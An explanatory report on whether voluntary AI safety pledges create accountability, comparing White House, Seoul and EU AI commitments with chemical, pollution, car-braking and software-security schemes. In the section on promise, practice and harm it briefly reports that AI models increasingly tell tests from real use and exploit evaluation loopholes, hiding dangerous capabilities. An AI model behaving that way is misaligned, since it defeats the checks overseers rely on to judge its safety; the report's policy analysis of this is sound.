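# Do voluntary AI safety commitments create real accountability? Evidence from voluntary security and safety programmes

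## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and what accountability requires

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to follow a safety or security practice that the law does not require at the time. Companies have promised, for example, to let outsiders test new models before release, to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and to publish what their models can and cannot do. Most of the promises come from frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments typically host the signing and announce the names, then leave the signatories, the companies that formally joined, to carry out the promises.

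The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management initiatives remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law. In *Learning From Other Models* (2024), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against relying entirely on voluntary best practices, and wanted some accountability measures to be compulsory, in proportion to the risk.

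### The main commitments since 2023

Three joint schemes and a set of individual company policies make up most of the record.

- July 2023, the White House commitments. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight pledges on testing before release, security and public trust. An online archive of AI policy documents holds the text as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September 2023, which made 15, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*
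- May 2024, the Seoul commitments. Sixteen organisations promised to publish a policy on severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below limits set in advance. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported, which brought the number to 20.
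- Companies' own safety frameworks, due under the Seoul text by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.
- 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal safety controls, with an outside auditor and a committee of the board to check them, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported.

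The two White House schemes relate to future law differently. The Biden administration presented the 2023 pledges as a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the companies meant to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect. An executive order on AI followed. A later administration rescinded it, but the pledges stayed in place. The 2026 Accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. Before the Accord, in June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine frontier models before their release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December 2026, his officials met the six companies that signed the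 Accord and agreed dates for its first steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### What accountability consists of

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check against the facts, whereas people often use the word to mean openness or simply good behaviour. He was writing about the officials and agencies of the European Union, but his definition can be applied to companies with little difficulty because it allows the actor to be an organisation.

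The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist; an explanation addressed to the world in general does not count. The actor must feel obliged to come forward and cannot be free to give whatever account it likes. Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, so an AI scheme does not fail the test merely because companies chose to join it. The forum must then be able to question the actor about whether its information is adequate and its conduct legitimate, and to reach a verdict.

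Some scholars hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, because without it an actor is only supplying information. He prefers the broader word "consequences", since ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without the power to formally punish anyone, and bad publicity can end a career without a tribunal. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Consequences must be possible, but no one has to actually suffer them for the relation to count as accountability.

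This definition excludes transparency and consultation, which AI companies and governments often offer in the name of accountability. A published report gives a forum information to work with, but publication alone does not oblige any particular body to read the report, ask about it or act on it. In consultation, outsiders comment on a policy before the company adopts it, whereas accountability comes afterwards, when the actor answers for what it did. The later paper *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places accountability basically after the fact, even where policy-makers anticipate it. Anticipation still matters, since an actor that expects a bad verdict may change course early.

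The AI texts meet some parts of this definition but not others. One of the three headline outcomes in the Seoul commitments is that organisations are "accountable" for safe development. Under this outcome, signatories commit to maintain internal accountability and governance frameworks and to assign roles and resources, so the forum is inside the company. They also promise to be publicly transparent about implementation, with exceptions for sensitive information, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking them. A signatory could keep this last promise by saying that no outsiders take part.

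The White House was a natural forum for the 2023 pledges, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor them or to tell the public how the companies were carrying them out. The researchers partly filled this gap by comparing the companies' public documents with their pledges and scoring each company. This was a form of judgement, but the companies did not owe the researchers an explanation and, apart from the pledge on public reporting, had not promised to make their evidence public. Bovens noticed a similar weakness in arrangements that make public agencies answer to charities and interest groups, which often lack the power to judge and sanction them.

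The Accord comes closer on paper, because an auditor and a board committee can ask questions and reach conclusions. But it sets no consequences for breaches, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026); Trump called it "morally binding". Companies could still be accountable under Bovens' definition, since customers, investors, courts or Congress could impose consequences instead. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies get to "define what counts as safety". If she is right, even an independent auditor would be judging a company by a standard the company wrote.

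### Promise, practice and harm

Claims that a safety scheme "worked" can mean that companies published a promise, that they changed a practice, or that less harm occurred. Companies may publish a promise without changing their practices, or change their practices without reducing harm.

Counting voluntary commitments can overstate how many developers are keeping them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). This is a single press report, and the developers may have provided access later.

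A company can also keep a promise without changing anything. Crowell & Moring observe that many AI developers already had internal safety teams when the Accord called for one. For those companies, this pledge added no new practice, though it may still be useful because a public promise can make it more awkward to disband the team later. Real changes can also be missed, because Wang and colleagues scored only what companies disclosed. A company that had changed its practice and said nothing would look as if it had done nothing.

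A promised safety practice reduces harm only if it works. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities can go undetected before release. A developer might therefore run every test it promised and still release a dangerous model.

Harm is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the accidents that matter most are rare. Suppose a severe accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a scheme halves that to 1%. The chance of ten years without an accident would be about 82% without the scheme and about 90% with it, so an observer could learn very little from an accident-free decade about whether the scheme had worked. For severe AI risks, most of the available evidence therefore concerns practices, and a separate argument is needed to infer effects on harm from changes in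 practice.

### How to measure what a scheme adds

The figure that matters is a scheme's additional effect: the change in conduct it causes, beyond what its members would have done anyway. The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose that members of a scheme had 10 safety incidents a year before it began and 7 a year afterwards. Their trade association would like to credit the scheme with all 3. But comparable companies outside the scheme went from 10 to 8 over the same period, perhaps because better tools became available or because an accident elsewhere frightened the whole industry. Members would probably have shared in that improvement without joining anything. What remains for the scheme is

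(10 − 7) − (10 − 8) = 1,

so it explains at most 1 of the 3.

It is "at most" because members may already have been improving faster than non-members for other reasons. This upper limit also assumes that the scheme did not affect non-members. If they copied its rules without joining, subtracting their improvement hides some of the scheme's effect. Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because a scheme that persuades members to report their mistakes more honestly can raise the recorded number while the true number falls.

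A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that comes from who joins a scheme, not from what the scheme does. If members had 6 incidents a year and non-members had 9, both before and after the scheme started, then members are safer, but the scheme did not make them so. A single comparison made after the scheme began cannot show this. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed the 2023 pledges earlier tended to score higher. The pledges may have had more time to influence these companies, or the White House may have started with the companies that already had the most safety staff. Scores from one point in time are consistent with both explanations. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did.

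The comparison is harder still for AI because hardly any large US developer is outside all the schemes. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed all three of the joint ones, and xAI has signed all but the first. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft attended the White House event in September 2026 but did not sign the Accord. Both had, however, signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, so using them as the untreated group would mean comparing companies under three sets of promises with companies under two. With so few companies, one firm's bad year could also dominate the result. Much of the evidence on additional effect therefore has to come from older schemes in other industries, which have had more members, more outsiders and more countable accidents, but are less similar to AI.

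### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose for a moment that a company cares only about money. Keeping a promise costs it an amount c, which it pays for certain. Breaking the promise saves c but exposes the company to a loss, L, if two things happen: someone detects the breach, with probability p, and someone then punishes it, with probability q. The expected loss is the product of the three, so keeping the promise pays only if

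c ≤ p × q × L.

Suppose a company promises to have outsiders test each new model, at a cost of $20 million. The chance that a breach is detected (p) is 0.5, the chance that a detected breach is punished (q) is 0.2, and the loss if it is punished (L) is $100 million. The expected loss from a breach is then 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $10 million. Breaking the promise saves $20 million, so the company expects to come out $10 million ahead. If q rises to 0.4, the expected loss becomes $20 million and the company breaks even. Any further increase in p, q or L makes keeping the promise cheaper than breaking it.

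Because the terms multiply, the expected loss is zero if any one of them is zero, however large the others are. A company that is certain to be caught but never punished expects to lose nothing, which is another form of Bovens' point about transparency. A ruinous penalty also has no effect if nobody outside the company can see a breach. When all three terms are above zero, a scheme's designers can choose which to raise. In the example, making detection certain (p = 1) while q stays at 0.2 reaches the same break-even point as doubling the chance of punishment.

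The cost c is easy to underestimate. For a frontier AI developer, it includes the testers' fees and the revenue and lead over competitors lost while a finished model waits. These losses grow as competition intensifies. If c rose from $20 million to $50 million, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the smallest sufficient penalty would rise from $100 million to $250 million. A company that keeps a promise when competition is weak may therefore break it when competition is strong, even if the wording and everyone's sincerity are unchanged.

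L should include damage to reputation as well as fines, because customers may leave, recruits may go elsewhere, and legislators may lose patience. On the other side of the inequality, the net cost of the promise falls if the company's leaders value the tests for their own sake or expect them to prevent accidents the company would have to pay for. In the first example, tests worth $12 million to the company would reduce the net cost to $8 million. That is less than the expected loss of $10 million, so the company would keep its promise without a stronger penalty. A company's decision rarely shows which motive was behind it. The day before the Accord was signed, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, according to a BBC report cited by MercoPress. Concern about the model, the company's reputation or lawsuits could each have led to that decision.

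Nobody has measured p, q and L for an AI commitment, and companies act on their own estimates of them. The condition still helps locate a scheme's weak point, and each of the following sections examines one of its terms or something that changes it. A company's reasons for joining bear on c and on what it hopes to gain. Precise wording, incident reporting and audits affect p. A company that is free to rewrite its promise can lower c and avoid a breach altogether. Peers, customers, gatekeepers and the law determine q and L.

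## Why companies join voluntary schemes, and which ones do

Joining a voluntary scheme can improve a company's reputation, please its customers and officials, help prevent stricter laws, or teach it better ways of working. A company can get several of these benefits without following the scheme's rules. Why companies join also affects how to interpret a scheme's results, because some benefits attract companies that were already careful and others attract companies with something to hide.

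### What companies hope to gain

The public often judges an industry as a whole. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a decade in which an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Other companies' accidents therefore hurt a careful company's reputation, and it could do little about this alone.

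Large, well-known companies that specialise in an industry have the most to lose when its reputation is bad. A company like DuPont may gain so much from a better image for chemicals that it will pay for improvements even if others contribute nothing. General Electric also makes many chemicals, but few people think of it as a chemical company, so it has less reason to contribute. This motive therefore attracts the most visible companies, and visibility is a poor guide to safety. It may also lead to public relations work instead of cleaner plants, since a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of them.

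Companies free ride when they benefit from a scheme's reputation without following its rules. They can do this only while outsiders cannot tell which members comply. King and Lenox point out that membership then works as a kind of insurance, because a polluter can cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it was not negligent. This insurance is most useful to companies that expect accidents or lawsuits. Jennifer Nash notes in a National Academies volume that companies can also benefit without joining, since they share in the gains from a trade association's lobbying.

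The companies that join voluntary schemes to win favour with customers and officials are a mixed group. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started 33/50, a programme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that public recognition and the chance to avoid liability and compliance costs were strong incentives to join. The EPA insisted that participation was "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008), so members could expect no relief from inspections. Even so, two of the studies reviewed in Vidovic and Khanna's *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011) found that plants with more inspections or penalties under clean-air law were more likely to join. Other companies simply wanted recognition for work already under way, according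 to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, so joining cost them almost nothing and changed very little of what they did.

Companies may also join to avoid binding rules, which government might impose if voluntary conduct falls short. But because a law would bind every company, each would prefer to leave the work of preventing it to the others. This problem is easier to overcome in a small field. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, examined six episodes, including the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA partly to avoid rules written by outsiders. Self-governance seemed more likely where the risk was prominent, the government looked ready to act and the field was small. Loke treats these findings as uncertain because there were only six cases and many came from biotechnology.

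The threat of regulation can lead some companies in a scheme to make a real effort even when others do nothing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, cite a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of companies cut their pollution while others free ride. The companies that make cuts accept the free riding because stricter regulation would cost them more.

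The chance to learn from peers should attract poor performers, because they have more low-cost improvements left to make. It is less clear whether they can use what they learn. King and Lenox describe an earlier study of 16 chemical facilities, which found that a voluntary programme had the most influence on companies that already had some environmental programme of their own.

### Responsible Care before outside certification

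The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association began in October 1989 and made a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper.

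Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which nobody outside the company had to verify. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for not meeting its requirements, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Outside certification became mandatory only in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. A member that ignored the codes in the 1990s therefore ran little risk of being caught, and even less of being punished.

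King and Lenox could study the scheme's results because US law had required plants to report their toxic releases since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the scheme. They combined these reports with employee numbers for 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They scored each plant on the gap between its actual and expected emissions, so that large plants would not score worse just because of their size.

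The scheme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, which together owned about a third of the plants. Members were larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than other firms, as one would expect if they joined to protect their reputations. They also tended to operate in the more polluting branches of the industry, and they emitted more than expected even for their size and branch. King and Lenox acknowledge that some of this could be an artefact, because members may have reported their emissions more accurately.

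Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After adjusting for size, starting level and other differences, the gap was 0.045 points a year on a pollution score with a standard deviation of 0.8 across firms, which is small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. But that comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it could have missed a real effect in either direction. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

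Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest the scheme may have directed outside attention towards companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what Responsible Care achieved. Lenox later credited the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

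Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection effect more directly, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution might join a scheme to get help, which would make the scheme look less effective than it is. The study therefore used influences on a plant's membership that should not directly affect its pollution. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole. Dow's Louisiana plant is then more likely to be in the scheme, but the pressure in New Jersey does not itself change the Louisiana plant's emissions. The method would fail if Dow also transferred cleaner technology from the New Jersey plant to the Louisiana one.

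They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent non-member plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of average decline. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figure. Their earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9% in air pollution intensity, and only in some versions of the analysis. But neither the draft nor the published paper found that members cut their average pollution more than comparable non-members did.

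### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists found a better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants, according to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. But they estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at member plants by 69%, based on modelled rates of 4.31 without the programme and 1.32 with it.

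This estimate depends on how they predicted membership. They used the share of a firm's toxic releases that clean-air law already required it to cut, because a firm with a high share could adopt the pollution code at little extra cost. They argue that equipment that cleans exhaust air does not itself prevent falls or explosions, so the legal pressure should affect accidents only through membership.

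The size of the reduction is doubtful. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant at all. Matching members with similar non-members instead gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The estimates also cannot all be right. The model predicts that, without the scheme, member plants would have 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants, but 6.70 accidents in chemical processes or involving breaches of relevant safety rules, which are only some of the total.

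Still, both methods point towards fewer accidents, and even the smaller estimate would mean about seven fewer a year across 1,037 member plants. The economists assume that each accident causes $26 million in property damage, so this would avoid about $180 million in damage a year.

Their explanation for the contrast with pollution is that preventing accidents was cheaper and more profitable. Fewer accidents reduce a company's liability and insurance costs. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety, and workers have an obvious interest in helping. Responsible Care encouraged this attention through self-audits, signed reports and meetings where chief executives pressed their slower peers. Cutting pollution more often required new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might never recover the money. The contrast could also come from differences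 in method, but the economic explanation is plausible. It suggests that voluntary schemes work best where members need a reminder to do something that already benefits them. An AI developer might likewise welcome a test that catches an embarrassing failure before launch but resist a rule that makes it hold back a finished product.

### The 33/50 programme and what followed

The EPA's 33/50 programme aimed to cut releases and transfers of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies joined. Unlike Responsible Care, the programme had numerical targets, but these applied to the country as a whole. No company had to promise a particular reduction, and companies could leave without penalty.

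The EPA announced that the 50% target had been reached in 1994, a year early, but this is little evidence of how much the programme itself contributed. Reductions were measured from 1988, three years before the programme began, so it could not have caused any that occurred before 1991. Treaty obligations on ozone-depleting chemicals and the 1990 changes to clean-air law also forced some of the cuts, as Resources notes.

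Researchers have since disagreed about whether the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme reduced releases. Khanna and Damon found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in chemical firms' releases between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 industry groups and concluded that the decline was a trend independent of the programme, although the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters. (This is Neha Khanna, not the Khanna of the earlier paper.) Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, used records of which facilities had joined and found that participants cut their releases faster, though the effect was weaker when they used records for whole firms.

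Facility records do not settle the matter, however. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined, and found no difference between those that had made their own commitment and those that had not. This comparison removes differences between companies that join and companies that do not, but it would miss a real effect if parent companies also improved the plants that had made no commitment. The two facility studies therefore measure somewhat different effects, and 33/50 may still have had a modest benefit.

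In 2008, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes from 1999 to 2007. *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008), an article in the trade publication Environmental Protection, reported that the results were disappointing. Darnall said that some participants took the credit without sticking to the goals. Others met the requirements, but these were weak, and companies outside the programmes might have set harder goals. Pooling studies cannot remove a selection effect that the studies themselves left in, so the analysis is better evidence that membership is a poor guide to performance than that joining makes companies perform worse.

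Across the programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan that Resources reviewed, stronger incentives greatly increased the number of participants but only slightly increased what each one achieved. Estimated effects ranged from zero to 28%, with the highest estimate for 33/50, despite the doubts about that programme. The estimates for energy and climate programmes were all below 10%. Denmark, for instance, refunded almost all of a green tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an efficiency agreement, and made them repay the refund if they broke the agreement. Studies estimated the resulting savings at 2 to 8%.

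### The race between developers

Companies in competition have a further reason to break a safety promise. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each comply with a safety rule or defect from it. Defecting is faster. The numbers show what each developer gains, with A's payoff first:

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by complying and 2 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both complied. This can happen even if neither is reckless, and learning that the other sincerely wants a safe outcome does not remove the incentive to defect.

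An expected penalty, e, reduces the payoff from defecting. It equals the expected loss from the previous section, p × q × L. A company that defects alone gets 4 − e, compared with 3 if it complies. If both defect, each gets 2 − e, compared with the 1 it could get by complying. Complying is therefore the better choice in both cases if e is above 1. With e = 1.5, for example, a defector gets 2.5 against a complier and 0.5 against another defector.

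But a voluntary scheme can usually punish only its members. If B joins and complies, A gets a payoff of 3 by joining and 4 by staying out and defecting. If B stays out and defects, A gets 1 by joining and 2 by staying out and defecting. The penalty that makes members comply therefore gives both companies a reason not to join.

One solution is a promise that binds the two companies only if both sign. If both sign, A gets 3, but if A refuses, neither is bound, both defect and A gets 2. Signing can no longer leave A worse off, because A is never bound alone. The government can also make staying out less attractive by threatening a law, as can customers by refusing to buy from companies that haven't signed.

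The game leaves out several things that could make cooperation easier. A developer might lose more from its own accident than it gains from speed, in which case there is no dilemma. The two developers may also face the same choice repeatedly, so each can respond to a broken promise by breaking its own. But cooperation may be harder than in the game, because real developers often cannot see whether a rival is complying, and more than two are racing.

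Formal models of AI races support a similar conclusion about penalties. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled many developers who tend to copy successful strategies. Developers could choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, and peers or an institution punished those who broke it. In the short races they modelled, such commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes. Punishing all risk-taking, including by developers who had made no commitment, could do harm by suppressing innovation that was worth the risk. The result supports only voluntary commitments that carry sanctions, and the White House commitments of 2023 had none.

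### Which AI companies signed

The 2023 White House commitments attracted companies with very different amounts at stake. The first seven included most of the leading US developers. The eight that followed in September were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues observe that some signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights was hardly appropriate for them. Such a company could share in the publicity while giving up much less than a frontier developer.

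Take-up was less complete for the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code.

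Meta and xAI both joined the Seoul commitments and later the White House Accord, which are general promises without penalties, but neither signed the full EU Code, a detailed text connected to enforceable law. This is as one would expect if companies weigh the burden of a promise before making it. A company may also object to a particular rule on its merits, however, and xAI did accept the Code's safety chapter. Amazon and Microsoft signed the EU Code but not the Accord, so companies do not fall into fixed groups of those that sign and those that refuse.

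The pattern also limits what anyone can learn from the higher scores of early signatories. The six companies that Wang and colleagues scored highest were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. All six signed in July 2023, and Inflection was the only other company that did. Because early signing and Forum membership overlap almost completely, the scores don't show whether these companies did better because they signed early, belonged to the Forum or had the resources of a large developer.

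The White House may also have approached the best-prepared companies first, much as the EPA first invited the 600 largest emitters to join 33/50. That group supplied more commitments than any later one, but its members were already large when they were invited, so their size was not a result of joining early. Economists studying the chemical industry could look for changes over time, because the law had required both members and non-members to report their emissions for two years before Responsible Care began. Wang and colleagues could not make that comparison because they had no such record from before the first signing.

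## How precise the promise is and how its fulfilment is reported

Outsiders can check a promise most easily if it specifies an amount, a date and a method of measurement, and if someone other than the company publishes the result. Precise wording and regular reporting both raise p, the chance that somebody detects a breach. Neither helps much without the other, because outsiders need to see the figures and know what would count as failure.

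Four US pledges differ widely in these respects:

| Pledge | What companies promised | Deadline | Measure of success | Who publishes the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' braking pledge, 2016 | Automatic emergency braking on nearly all new light vehicles | 1 September 2022 | Share of vehicles with a system that passes a set test | The regulator and an insurers' research institute, every year, for each company |
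| Secure by Design pledge, 2024 | A good-faith effort towards seven software security goals | One year after signing | Mostly the company's choice | The company |
| White House AI commitments, 2023 | Eight pledges on testing, security and public trust | None | None | The company, for one of the eight pledges |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal controls, a monitoring team, an outside auditor and a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Mostly whether a team, auditor or process exists | The company announces its process; no plan to publish findings |

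### One figure for each carmaker

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make it standard on virtually all their new light vehicles by 1 September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans three years later. They made this promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers.

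The pledge included a test in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 12 and 25 miles an hour. Its automatic brakes had to slow it by at least 10 miles an hour in one run or 5 in both. The regulator and the Institute treated "virtually all" as at least 95% of a company's production. Every year they named each carmaker and published the share it had reached. The carmakers supplied the figures, but a false figure would have been risky because any buyer or journalist could find out whether a model came with automatic braking.

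In December 2017, only four of the 20 companies reported having the system on more than half of their 2017 vehicles. By the end of 2020, ten had passed 95%. In December 2023, the Institute reported that the carmakers had fulfilled the pledge for light vehicles.

There is also good evidence that the promised equipment works. The Institute's researchers found that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as the same models without them. The share of cars with the system is therefore a reasonable guide to the harm avoided, and few promises in this field have such a measure.

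The yearly figures are strong evidence that the carmakers kept their promise and much weaker evidence that they would have acted differently without it. NHTSA expected the pledge to make the system standard three years sooner than a formal rule could, but nearly the whole market had signed, so there was no group of non-signatories to compare with. The Institute also considered crash-prevention systems in its safety awards, which carmakers like to advertise, so the awards may have given them a separate reason to install the system.

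Even so, NHTSA issued a binding rule in April 2024, after Congress had instructed it to. The 2016 test was easy to pass. A car could slow from 25 miles an hour to 15, hit the vehicle in front and still comply. The pledge also left out pedestrians. From September 2029, the rule would require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour, and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, arguing that available technology could not meet it. The same companies had kept their earlier promise, but they had helped to set it at a level they could easily meet, and a precise promise gave them no reason to do more.

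### Good faith as a standard

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) chose looser wording for software. It launched a pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies that make software for businesses. In CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, each company promises "a good-faith effort" over the following year to work towards seven goals:

- more use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
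- fewer default passwords shared by every copy of a product
- fewer flaws of one or more common types
- wider installation of security patches by customers
- a published policy for outsiders who find flaws
- fuller public records of flaws
- better evidence for customers who suspect an intrusion.

Some of these goals are easy to check. Within a year, a company must publish a policy that allows members of the public to test its products, gives them a clear way to report flaws and promises not to sue those who act in good faith. Anyone can check the company's website for this policy. The pledge also requires a company's entries in the public database of software flaws to include the type of flaw, and outsiders can count how many do.

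Other goals depend on what a company chooses to measure. A company that raises the share of its users with multi-factor authentication from 20% to 22% has made measurable progress, and so has one that raises it from 20% to 90%. A company can also start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. CISA's examples of measurable progress on default passwords include a blog post describing how the company is moving away from them.

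A company can also keep the pledge without making measurable progress. CISA only encourages it to explain, within the year, what it tried and what difficulties it met, and the company may give this explanation to CISA alone. A company would break the pledge by not trying in good faith, which is very hard for outsiders to prove. CISA adds that it neither enforces the pledge nor verifies whether companies follow it.

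This wording came partly from bargaining. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's original version contained firmer commitments, but industry executives resisted them because they feared the agency was trying to regulate software security. Jack Cable, the CISA adviser who helped run the pledge, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that the goals had to be ambitious but companies also had to feel comfortable committing to them. The software field is more varied than the car market, which made a single test harder to write. Still, a deadline for removing default passwords from new products would have been at least as precise as the carmakers' promise.

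### How many software companies reported progress

The list of signatories grew quickly. It had 248 names after six months, and Easterly, in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, counted more than 250 while she was CISA's director. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267. In July 2026, the security company Bright Defense gave a figure of 367 in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*. That is exactly 100 more than CISA's list, so it may reflect new signatories or a mistyped digit.

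Reports of progress were much less common. At the six-month mark, Cable knew of about 15 concrete reports of measurable progress, equal to 6% of the signatories at the time, though no company had yet reached its deadline. In June 2025, a year after the first 68 companies signed, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* had entries for only ten companies. Even if all ten were among the original 68, they would be 15% of the companies whose deadline had passed.

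But CISA's page misses some reports. The security company Bugcrowd praised Tenable and Trend Micro for publishing detailed progress, and neither was among the ten companies on the page. The page can also make reporting look more complete than it was, because a company could be listed without covering all seven goals. For example, the three posts under Amazon Web Services were all about multi-factor authentication or the central controls around it. Bugcrowd complained that many signatories had shared nothing tangible after six months, but it gave no count, and it sells services that help companies meet one of the goals. There seems to be no complete independent count of which companies reported on which goals.

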